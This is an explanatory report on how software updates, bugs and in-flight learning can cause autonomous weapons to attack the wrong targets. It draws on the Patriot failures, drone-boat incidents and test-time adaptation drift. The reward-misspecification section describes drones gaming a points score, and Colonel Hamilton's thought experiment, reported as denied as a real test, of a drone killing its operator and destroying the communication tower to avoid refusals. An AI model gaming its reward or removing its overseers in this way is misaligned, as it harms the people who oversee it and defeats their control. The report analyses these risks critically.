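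A new lens can also cause an area limit to fail. If engineers fit the 90-degree lens but forget to update the camera constant that the software uses to estimate distance from an object's size, every estimate is about 1.7 times the true distance. A correctly classified truck 400 metres away is then estimated to be 693 metres away, and the software may place it outside a town when it is inside.

A weapon can also get worse without any change to its hardware. Many thermal cameras adjust their contrast automatically from frame to frame. In one sequence that Lenhard and colleagues examined, the detector lost a drone after an abrupt change in contrast, although the drone was still visible. A manufacturer's update to the camera's own software could alter these adjustments, so an updated camera needs the same tests as a new one.

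### Checking an update before release

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check that everything that worked before still works. For a weapon's recognition software, the test should report results for each class separately, and a worse result for ambulances should block the release even if the average improves. A test with 50 ambulances is too small to detect a slight deterioration, but a rise from 1 error to 6 is large enough for engineers to investigate.

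The pictures of protected objects should form a frozen test set that developers never use for training. Otherwise the software may do well only because it has already seen those pictures. Ukraine's arrangement could suit this, because the ministry could run a hidden test on the platform before approving a model. When a drone gets a new camera, testers still have to film ambulances with it and add the footage to the set, since the old pictures only test the old camera.

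Engineers can also reduce negative flips during training. Schumann and colleagues blended the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the old and new versions, which reduced negative flips without losing the new version's gain in accuracy. They tested this on language software, so a weapons developer would have to repeat the tests with images.

A staged release begins with a trial in which the new version cannot cause an attack. Engineers can run the old and new versions on video from piloted drones and have people look at the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 2% of 100,000 frames, people only have to check 2,000 frames. They will miss errors that both versions make, but will see most of what the update changed. This trial matters especially for self-targeting drones without a radio link, because those drones send nothing back and engineers would learn little from releasing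 a few of them first.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a problem appears. It requires a record of each drone's software, training data and camera, and may require someone to reach drones already in boxes near the front. The old version may no longer work well if the update was a response to new camouflage or came with a new camera. In that case, it may be safer to ground the drones or return the choice of target to pilots.

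### When does an update need a new review?

When a weapon is changed after its initial operational tests, the U.S. Department of Defense requires further testing to ensure that the change has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must identify any new operating states and use automated tools whenever feasible. The department also requires monitoring for changes in the environment, the data inputs and how operators use the weapon.

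Some changes require senior review as well as testing. Three senior officials must review a modified autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, so that the approval no longer covers it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review but must still be retested. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

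The directive does not define "substantially". Adding pickups to a list that contained only tanks plainly changes the targets and should require a new review. A weekly update that retrains the network on new pictures of the same tanks is harder to judge, because its developers could argue that the algorithm is the same and only some of the network's numbers have changed slightly.

Nguyen and colleagues' results are a good reason to reject that argument. By their measure, the trained numbers changed less in round 3 than in round 2, yet the loss on the first collection was about 17 times as large. Reviewers should therefore judge an update by how the updated model behaves on fixed tests.

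They should also compare it with the version that officials approved. Suppose the weapon initially misreads 2% of ambulances, and each weekly update raises that share by 0.2 percentage points. On a test with 50 ambulances, each update would add an average of 0.1 errors, so a comparison with the previous week's version would probably miss the change. After a year, the share would be 12.4%. The directive refers to the previously approved weapon, which supports a comparison with the approved version.

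Officials could make weekly updates workable by defining in advance which ones are allowed. They might approve retraining on new pictures of the same target classes, from the same cameras and kinds of terrain, as long as the updated model does no worse on any protected class than the approved version. Any other update would go back to them. The rules may change, however, because the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to Hindustan Times.

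Software can already change much faster than once a week. On 24 February 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed American jet, switched mission software during a flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Shield AI's Hivemind flew a series of test tasks, and then Anduril's Lattice took over and flew the same ones. Both programs already existed, so this was neither retraining nor learning in flight. The article doesn't mention weapons or target recognition.

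The US Air Force made the change possible by separating mission software, which carries out a pilot's broad instructions, from the flight software that keeps the aircraft safe in the air. Developers can update the mission software often without endangering airworthiness, but the separation doesn't protect people on the ground if the mission software also identifies targets. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said of the software, "You're going to keep getting better and better." The software may improve on average, but testers would still have to check each new version for negative flips with the sensors of each aircraft that uses it. Two competing programs, each updated weekly on two types of jet, would produce four new combinations to check every week.

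## How do software bugs cause wrong attacks, and can testing find them?

A drone's recognition network depends on ordinary code that reads the camera, keeps time, calculates positions and steers. A bug is a mistake in this code that makes the program behave differently from what its programmers intended. In a model error, the code works as intended, but the network has learned to classify some objects incorrectly, such as when it gives a combine harvester a 79% score for being a tank.

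A software bug and a model error can look the same to bystanders, for example when a drone flies into a bus, but they need different fixes. Programmers fix a bug by correcting the code, while a model error may require retraining the network on more pictures of buses. Engineers who have a recording of the flight can often tell which occurred by running the last frames through the network again. If it labels the bus "tank", the model was wrong, but if it labels the bus correctly, they should look for a bug in the code that used the label.

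### Correct recognition, wrong attack

A network outputs a class as a number, and a separate list gives each number a name. Suppose the list is 0 for bus, 1 for tank and 2 for truck, and the mission file permits attacks on class 1. The developers then add ambulances and retrain the network, and their tools put the names in alphabetical order. Ambulance becomes 0, bus 1, tank 2 and truck 3. If nobody updates the mission file, the drone will attack buses. Tests of the network won't reveal this, because they use the new list. A high confidence threshold won't prevent it either, because the network can correctly give a bus a score of 99% for class 1.

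A similar bug can give a target the wrong position. One program may measure the target's direction from the drone's nose, while another reads the same number as a direction from north. The two directions are the same when the drone flies north, so test flights that all go north would never expose the bug. If the drone flies east and a truck is 400 metres ahead, the software places the truck 400 metres north of the drone, about 566 metres from its true position. It then checks the wrong place against the area limit and the no-strike list.

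Bugs can also make a drone act on old data. A tracking program that loses a truck behind trees can predict its position for a moment, but has to delete the track if the truck doesn't reappear. If a bug keeps the track for 5 seconds without updating its position, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour will have moved 83 metres, and the drone may dive at whatever is now where the truck was. A frozen camera image can be worse, because it produces the same detection in every frame and so satisfies a rule that requires five detections in a row.

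Software can also mistake a failed sensor for an empty scene. Suppose a drone may attack only if its thermal camera shows nobody near the target. The camera fails and sends no image, so the detector returns an empty list of people, as it would over an empty field. Designs in which checks can only cancel an attack have this weakness, because a crashed check cancels nothing. Programmers can prevent this by blocking the attack unless each check confirms that it has just processed a fresh image.

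### A tenth of a second in binary

The best-documented failures of this kind involve Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, in 1991 and 2003. In both cases, Patriot used rules that programmers had written by hand, not modern machine learning.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

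Once the radar had detected something like a Scud, the software predicted where the missile would be next and looked only in that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal. The computer's 24-bit registers cut them off, which left

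$$0.1 \times (1-2^{-20})$$

This is too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the calculated time was behind by

$$360{,}000 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}$$

| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

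According to GAO, a Scud would fall outside the range gate after about 20 hours of continuous operation, and the Patriot battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

Skeel, a computer scientist, pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the mathematics so far does not quite explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are behind by nearly the same amount, the errors nearly cancel. An interval of 10 seconds would be wrong by about 10 microseconds, in which a Scud travels roughly 2 centimetres. Skeel learned that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion when they adapted Patriot to fast missiles. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, but the programmers missed some of them. On this account, the partial correction did more damage than the original error, because the software subtracted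 an inaccurate time from an accurate one and the whole 0.343-second error remained.

Short tests could not have found the problem, however often they were repeated. Patriot's designers expected it to run for only a few hours in one place, and after two hours the gate has moved only about 14 metres, so a test of that length could still succeed.

Israeli crews found the fault because they recorded their systems' data. On 11 February the American project office received Israeli figures showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after 8 hours. American commanders also had portable recorders but didn't use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Crews could have reset the clock by restarting the computer every few hours, and each restart took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected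 software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

A correct clock might still not have saved the barracks, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. The bug caused a missed target rather than a wrong attack. In an attack drone, however, a timing error can make the software put the target in the wrong place. Suppose the camera's clock and the navigation clock differ by 0.343 seconds while the drone turns at 30 degrees a second. The software gets the direction wrong by about 10 degrees and places a truck 400 metres away about 72 metres from its true position. That is more than three times the 20-metre error allowed for by the margin around the clinic in the earlier example.

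### Friendly aircraft classified as missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were "very broad". The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The report concluded that the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

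This part of the accident happened because the rule was wrong, as the target profile in Zaporizhzhia reportedly was. It was neither a bug nor a model error, since the code did what its programmers intended and used no trained neural network. The program would therefore have passed a test that only compared it with its specification.

The battery sent the Tornado a coded radio request to identify itself as friendly, and the lack of a reply also counted as evidence against the aircraft. The inquiry thought the most likely reason was that the Tornado's identification device had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. A missile doesn't reply either, so the software could not use the missing reply to tell the aircraft from a missile. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

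The crew followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. According to the ministry, they had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the time as less than 10 seconds. The ministry says that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. That is a good reason to build in a delay when a weapon's own side can safely wait, but a crew facing a real missile may not survive one.

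The second aircraft was an American F/A-18, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Having several groups confirm a target adds little if they all rely on the same classification. Robert Riggs, a reporter who travelled with Patriot batteries, told CBS News that crews saw incoming missiles on their screens that sometimes turned out to be friendly aircraft and sometimes did not exist. A bug could produce these phantom tracks, but so could other faults. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

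The board also explains that Patriot could do so badly despite a very low error rate because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. In the 30 days of the campaign, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. Patriot wrongly shot down about 1 in every 20,000 friendly flights, a false-alarm rate of 0.005%, but 2 of the American batteries' 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. A self-targeting drone over a busy road would have the same problem, because few of the vehicles it detected would be targets.

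Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had already revealed that Patriot misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crew training left out the findings and taught operators to trust the system. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors but never tested that assumption.

### Drone boats and aircraft in 2025 and 2026

Each of the recent failures described here involved code that an armed drone also needs, though none was an attack. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a US Navy drone boat out of a Californian harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy told DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command", but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it (*Navy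 experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

The opinion article *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) calls the boat a "rogue drone" that escaped human control for three minutes. The Navy's account gives no sign that the boat's software had selected a destination.

Weeks later, in another Navy test, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported. Marine Link reported that an unnamed source blamed both incidents on software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. If the source is right, each program may have worked on its own but failed when connected to the other.

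On 6 April 2026, General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet built to fly alongside crewed fighters, shortly after take-off. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the company blamed the way the autopilot calculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. That brief description fits either a coding mistake or a wrong figure that somebody entered. The autopilot was a new design, according to the company's president in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Flights resumed after software changes.

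Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) found that Shield AI's V-BAT drone had crashed more than 50 times in 18 months, but that count doesn't separate crashes caused by software from the rest. The company replied that mishaps are common for this kind of aircraft and that it has a strong safety record.

### How many clean trials are enough?

The rule used earlier for attacks without a civilian death also applies to tests. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 missions end in a wrong attack, they need about 30,000 missions without one, which takes more than four years at 20 a day. If one mission goes wrong, they need about 47,000 in total, and if two do, about 63,000. Each company in Ukraine's September 2026 test had at most three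 attempts. Three flights without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, since $(1-0.63)^3$ is about 5%.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. An ordinary program that receives the same recording 30,000 times will usually give the same answer each time, so those runs amount to a single trial. Strictly, the count also restarts after every update, because the earlier missions tested different software. Those missions still provide some evidence if most of the code has not changed, and regression tests help to check that nothing else broke. But even a small update can leave a serious fault, as the Patriot system failed after its programmers changed a few places in the code and missed others.

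These numbers apply when testers treat the software as a sealed box and want to know how often it fails. Testers looking for particular bugs can find them with much less testing. One flight in each of four directions would expose the confusion between the nose and north, and a single 100-hour run would have exposed the Patriot's clock error. But somebody has to think of the right test, and tests aimed at known weaknesses don't give a failure rate.

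### What simulation, proofs and cut-offs add

In a simulation, developers can quickly run 30,000 missions and safely test what happens when a camera disconnects or a clock runs late. But the failure rate they measure applies only to the simulated conditions. Suppose the simulation covers 95% of the situations the drone will meet, and the drone never fails in those but fails once in every 100 missions in the other 5%. Its real failure rate is 1 in 2,000, five times the limit that the 30,000 clean runs seemed to establish. A simulator can also share a bug with the drone. If both use the same faulty code to convert coordinates, the two errors can cancel out, so that every simulated attack lands in the right place despite the bug.

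Formal verification, the kind of proof described earlier for rules of conduct, covers every input that its assumptions allow, including those nobody tried. It suits the parts of a drone's software that don't learn, such as clocks, coordinates and area limits. If engineers had tried to prove that the Patriot's range gate never shifts by more than 100 metres, the proof would have failed, and a verification tool could have found a run of 20 hours as a counterexample. But if they had assumed, much as Army officials did, that nobody would run a battery for more than a few hours, the proof would have succeeded and the Scud would still have hit the barracks.

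Such proofs still can't cover recognition, because nobody has mathematically defined which pixels show a tank. They would not have saved the Tornado either, unless somebody had first noticed that the rule was too broad.

A runtime monitor is a smaller program that checks the main one during the mission. It can verify that images are recent, that two estimates of position agree, and that the mission file and the network use the same list of classes. If a check fails, the drone breaks off the attack. This would catch several of the bugs described above, including some that testers had missed. A monitor cannot catch an error that looks normal, such as when the network labels a bus "tank" with high confidence in a place where a tank is plausible.

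Monitors also raise false alarms. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm each minute would needlessly end about 26% of 30-minute missions. Operators might then switch it off, much as American commanders left their recorders unused in 1991.

Engineers can build an independent cut-off as separate hardware, such as a timer that disarms the warhead at 8 a.m. whatever the main computer does. On the Navy's drone boat, a switch that disconnected the engine during towing would have worked whether a person or a program sent the command. If the main software fails dangerously in 1 mission in 1,000 and the cut-off fails in 1 of 100 cases where the drone needs it, both fail in 1 mission in 100,000. Testers can check the two rates separately with about 3,000 and 300 trials without a failure, instead of the 300,000 they would need to test the combination.

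The saving depends on the cut-off and the main software failing independently. Suppose both use the same satellite receiver, and a false position from it causes 10% of the main software's failures. The cut-off also fails in all of those cases, so both fail together in about 1 mission in 9,000. A cut-off also stops only what it measures, so the timer would not prevent an attack on a bus at 7:55.

### Code written by AI

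AI tools now write large units of code and the tests for it, according to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025). The Pentagon's rules for such code, in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September 2026. (Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) notes that "Department of War" is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense.) The rules classify AI-generated code as "unverified input" and hold developers fully accountable for it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security. The rules also require a record of the models and important datasets used to generate or test software.

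The rules exempt department-funded research and prototype software until it enters acquisition or operational use. This is reasonable for a laboratory experiment, but in a war a prototype can reach the front quickly, and reviewers would then have to examine code that people had already built on.

Human review is useful, but reviewers can miss bugs outside the lines they read. In the Patriot's software, the new conversion was correct and the bug was in lines that nobody had changed, so a reviewer who read only the changes would have missed it. Reviewers also need to know which parts of the code are critical. They may not recognize that an alphabetical list of class names is critical, even if the mission file depends on its order.

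The rules apply the same review to tests that AI writes. This matters because an AI tool can make the same mistake in a program and its test. If it treats an angle measured from the drone's nose as one measured from north in both the program and the test, the program will pass. Developers can reduce this risk by having someone who has not seen the code work out the expected answers from the specification.

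## What changes if the weapon learns during a mission?

Testers can only examine software that exists before launch, so if a weapon keeps learning in flight, the version that attacks may be one nobody has tested. It is often hard to tell whether a drone does this, because people use the word "adaptive" both for software that learns in flight and for software that doesn't.

### What "adaptive" can mean

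Many systems described as adaptive run a fixed model. Its output changes with its input, but its weights stay as they were at launch. Scaleout's ranking software seems to work this way, although it can switch to a more valuable vehicle during the flight.

In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a system that Scout AI demonstrated in California. After someone entered a command, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission, and smaller models on a ground vehicle and its drones carried it out. One drone blew up an unarmed truck. The company's chief executive contrasts this adaptive autonomy with older systems that follow fixed scripts. The company retrains its models for military tasks, but Jacobs mentions no change to them during the test.

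In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts its own parameters to suit current conditions. For example, a drone trained on clear-weather pictures might fly into fog. It has no labelled pictures of the fog, so it adjusts its network using its own guesses or the general statistics of the new images. Researchers have tested many such methods on ordinary photographs, but no published account of a fielded attack drone describes one.

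In adaptive targeting, a weapon uses its own experience during operation to change what it treats as a target or how it chooses among targets. For example, a drone might detect large explosions after hitting two trucks parked beside barns, and then start attacking other trucks beside barns. No fielded weapon is known to do this. The ICRC, which would have strong reason to publicise one, describes autonomous weapons as relying on pre-programmed target profiles. An army could be hiding such a weapon, but that is speculation.

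Most attack drones explode on their first target, so they couldn't learn much from their results. Adaptive targeting would need a drone that drops explosives and flies on, or a group of drones that share results by radio. Serhii Beskrestnov believes Russia's V2U drone helps to train a neural network, but this would not be adaptive targeting if people do the training between flights.

### How self-training drifts

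Many test-time methods use self-training, in which software treats its own answers as correct labels and trains on them. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes the typical design, which uses two copies of the network. The "teacher" labels each batch of new images, and the "student" trains on those labels without anyone checking them. The teacher's parameters then move slightly towards the student's.

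A much simpler program shows how this can go wrong. Suppose it scores each vehicle from 0 to 10 for how much its load resembles launch tubes. Trucks average 2 and rocket launchers average 8, so the program sets the boundary halfway between them, at 5, and labels anything above it a launcher. Each time it labels a vehicle a launcher, it moves the launcher average one-tenth of the way towards that vehicle's score, which also moves the boundary. Four trucks loaded with pipes then drive past.

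| Truck | Value | Boundary before | Label | Launcher average after | Boundary after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.20 | 5.00 | Launcher | 7.72 | 4.86 |
| 2 | 4.90 | 4.86 | Launcher | 7.44 | 4.72 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 4.72 | Launcher | 7.17 | 4.58 |
| 4 | 4.60 | 4.58 | Launcher | 6.91 | 4.46 |

The original program would have made one mistake and rejected the other three trucks. The learning program accepted a doubtful truck, used it as an example of a launcher, and so became more likely to accept the next truck.

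Real launchers would raise the average again, but slowly. After the first mistake, the program would have to encounter four typical launchers in a row before it again rejected a truck with a value of 4.90. On a road where only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are targets, several more pipe trucks could easily appear before then.

Video makes this worse. If the program updates after every frame, one second of video of the first truck at 30 frames a second lowers the launcher average to 5.3 and the boundary to 3.7.

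TENT, a popular method, uses no explicit labels. It adjusts the network to reduce the entropy of its answers, a measure of how undecided they are:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Scores of 0.70 for tank, 0.25 for truck and 0.05 for car have an entropy of 0.75, while scores of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 have an entropy of 0.39. In the earlier example of conformal prediction, the drone held fire with the first set of scores but could attack with the second. TENT pushes the network from the first set towards the second without any new evidence that the vehicle is a tank.

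### Drift in experiments

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reproduced this kind of drift in a simulation with two classes. The researchers drew 6,000 numbers, half centred on 0 and half on 2, with so much overlap that even the best boundary would misclassify about 16%. A program received the numbers ten at a time and adjusted itself after each batch, while the researchers flipped 10% of the labels it had correctly given to one class. The program gradually assigned more numbers to the other class, although both remained equally common. The researchers saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with added noise, blur and other damage.

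The direction of the drift matters in a weapon because a drone that starts labeling other objects "civilian car" will miss its targets, while one that starts labeling them "tank" will attack cars. The confidence threshold may not help, because repeated training on bad labels also raises confidence in wrong answers, according to *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026).

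*Less is More* (2024) reports that a TENT-based method reached an error rate of 60.9% on a similar collection with 100 classes. Another method did well at first, then gradually got worse, so a short test would have missed the problem. But drift is not inevitable. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in three methods, including TENT, over 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C with six kinds of damage. TENT's accuracy on noisy images rose from 74.37% to 76.37% when the same noise returned 160 batches later.

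These results are compatible, since a collection with 100 classes is harder than one with 10, and the researchers may have used different settings. The second result is encouraging but covers only 256 updates, which take just over four minutes at one update a second. At that rate, a drone that circles for half an hour would make 1,800. CIFAR-10-C also has equal numbers of every class, unlike footage of a road with few targets.

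Researchers have proposed several safeguards, some better suited to weapons than others. One is to train the software only on answers above a high threshold. If the program in the example had learned only from values above 6, none of the pipe trucks would have moved the boundary. But *Less is More* points out that a fixed threshold can also discard correct answers, so the model learns less about the new conditions. In fog, the model may most need the doubtful images that the threshold excludes.

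Another safeguard encourages the network to spread its answers over more classes, so that it doesn't assign everything to one. This could be dangerous over an ordinary road. If 1% of vehicles are targets, pushing for a more even spread will make the network classify civilian vehicles as targets.

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) instead averages the model's predictions over altered copies of each image, trains with a slowly changing teacher model, and preserves information from the original model. This method showed no sign of accumulating errors in the tests in *Less is More*, but it needed up to 32 extra runs of the network per image. With all 32, a drone's computer that can just manage 30 frames a second would process fewer than one.

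The software can also store images from different times and train on a mixture, so that one truck doesn't dominate the training. Or it can periodically reset itself to the tested version, which limits how long an error can build up but discards whatever the model has learned about the fog.

### Points for destroyed targets

Adaptive targeting would also need a measure of success. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. Reward misspecification means the score differs from what people want.

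Suppose a group of reusable drones earns one point for every target its log records as destroyed. In the earlier road example, software that makes 9 correct reports and about 50 wrong ones could earn about 59 points if the log counts every hit. Stricter software that makes 8 correct reports and 1 wrong one would earn 9. Learning from this score would make the software less strict about identifying targets, although nobody intended that.

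The obvious remedy is a penalty for wrong attacks, but it works only if somebody detects them. Let $p$ be the probability that an object is a real target, $q$ the share of wrong attacks that somebody detects, and $c$ the number of points each detected one costs. An undetected wrong attack still earns a point, because the log lists it as a success. The expected score from attacking is

$$p + (1-p)\,[(1-q) - qc]$$

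If holding fire scores zero, attacking pays when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{q(1+c)}$$

The table uses a penalty of 99 points.

| Share of wrong attacks detected | Probability above which attacking pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0 |

If people detect every wrong attack, the threshold is the same one that decision theory gave for a wrong attack 99 times as bad as a miss. If they discover only 1 wrong attack in 100, the drone scores best by attacking everything. Developers could raise the penalty to compensate, but they would have to know how many errors go undetected. The drone would also score better by attacking in places where people are unlikely to examine the wreck.

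### Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment

The most famous example of a badly chosen score is a story about events that never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that earned points for each air defence it destroyed, but whose operator sometimes refused it permission to attack. "It killed the operator", Hamilton said, because that person was keeping it from its objective, as quoted in The Irish Times' *AI controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023). Later in the story, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

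Hamilton had called this a simulated test, but he soon told the magazine of the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment, according to Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator*. The War Zone's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test* reports that an Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. In October 2026, the website of the Belarusian broadcaster CTV.BY still carried a report of the test as a real event.

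Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see this. He is right about the scoring problem. If the drone loses points when the operator refuses a strike but loses none for killing the operator, it can score higher by killing the operator. Adding a penalty for killing the operator still leaves the communications tower unprotected, and developers can't list everything a drone might destroy to avoid a refusal.

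But the story also requires a weapon that can fire without permission. If separate hardware keeps the warhead locked until a "go" signal arrives, destroying the tower gains nothing. The drone would also have to learn the tactic, probably over many simulated missions in which it could attack the operator. A network with fixed weights would not learn it during a real mission. A poorly designed score is more likely to make the drone identify targets too loosely, because the drone only has to do slightly more of what it already does.

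Giving the weapon points only for approved attacks would remove the incentive to silence the operator, but it would also reward the weapon for anything that gets approval, such as showing the operator the one frame in which a load of pipes looks most like launch tubes.

### Should weapons that learn in use be banned?

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, a position it repeated after the November 2026 conference, according to Anews. It bases this on an existing rule against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. To direct a weapon, a user has to know roughly what it will do. If learning changes the weapon after activation, it may use force in ways the user did not foresee. The ICRC concludes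 that such a weapon would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

The ICRC also says that states must conduct a new legal review whenever machine learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. A drone that updated its recognition network every second could need a review every second, which no state could carry out. This duty alone would therefore come close to banning such drones.

The argument is convincing for adaptive targeting, but less so when the ICRC lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable, without limiting this to weapons that learn in use. In 2023, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General similarly called machine-learning algorithms "fundamentally unpredictable software", according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A network whose weights stay fixed normally gives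 the same picture the same score every time, so people can test its scores even if they can't explain them.

Supporters of more autonomy point to what the enemy may do. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports experts' warnings that the American military must find ways to fight fast enemy AI agents that may lack the same oversight. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Wired that the United States needs military AI to remain competitive, but that it is hard to verify that such models are reliable. Musandu argues that conflicts change so quickly and unpredictably that software will have to adapt to unfamiliar material.

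These are good reasons to update weapons often, but they don't show that a weapon has to learn during a flight. An enemy usually needs days or weeks to put new netting on its trucks, and engineers can retrain the model between missions. The light, the weather, the jamming and the condition of the drone are most likely to change within half an hour. The case for learning in flight is therefore much stronger for steering than for deciding what counts as a launcher.

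Learning in flight also gives the enemy a new way to manipulate the drone. In the pipe-truck example, four vehicles moved the boundary from 5.00 to 4.46. Enemy soldiers who knew this could drive a series of decoys past the drone, each slightly more like a bus than the one before, until it wasted its explosives on buses. They could also teach it to label launchers as trucks.

Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, would let AI decide whom to kill once it does so better than people, according to Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026). He also wants tests to confirm that the software does exactly what its designers intended under specific rules. A weapon that learns in use can't easily meet that condition. A fixed recognition network scores each picture independently, but a learning network's score may depend on all the pictures it has already processed. Ten vehicles can arrive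 in about 3.6 million different orders, and each order could change how the weapon scores later pictures slightly differently.

Defenders of bounded learning could answer that testers don't need to try every sequence of events, because they can run thousands of simulated missions with the learning switched on and measure how often the weapon makes a wrong attack after each one. Commanders already accept similar uncertainty with artillery, where they know the measured spread of the shells but not exactly where each will land. This answer is reasonable if the simulated missions resemble the real ones. The ICRC doubts that probabilistic predictions would let a commander anticipate such a weapon's effects. Enemy decoys support that doubt, because an opponent would look for the sequences that the testers left out.

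Limiting how far the network's numbers may move would not be enough. In Nguyen and colleagues' retraining experiment, the smaller change caused the much larger loss of accuracy. It would be better for the drone to carry 500 labelled pictures of ambulances, buses and other protected objects, test itself on them after each update, and go back to the tested version of the network if it misread more of them than before. At 50 pictures a second, each check would take 10 seconds. This would catch some forgetting, but not errors on objects missing from the pictures.

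### Learning within bounds

One compromise is to let navigation adapt while the target classes stay fixed. A drone could learn how a strong wind or a damaged propeller affects its steering, and mistakes would quickly show up as a difference between the planned and actual paths. Kendall described flying in an F-16 that software controlled during a mock dogfight. Each time the aircraft reached its minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, the software pulled it up and then resumed the manoeuvre. Engineers can enforce a limit like that even on a controller that learns, because an altimeter measures altitude directly, whereas no instrument measures whether a truck is civilian.

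Navigation still needs some protection. If a jammed drone changes how it estimates its position and the estimate drifts by 300 metres, the area limit and the no-strike list both fail. The software that checks those limits should therefore estimate position with a method that does not learn in flight.

Freezing the target classes has to mean freezing the recognition network as well as the list of names. In the pipe-truck example, the list never changed, but the program started labelling different vehicles as launchers. A UN expert group's draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, would bar a weapon from making significant changes to its own mission parameters without human intervention, including changes it learns during use. If "mission parameters" covers only the area, the time and the list of classes, a drone whose network changed during the mission could comply while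 attacking pipe trucks. Negotiators could prevent this by also covering changes in which objects the weapon would attack.

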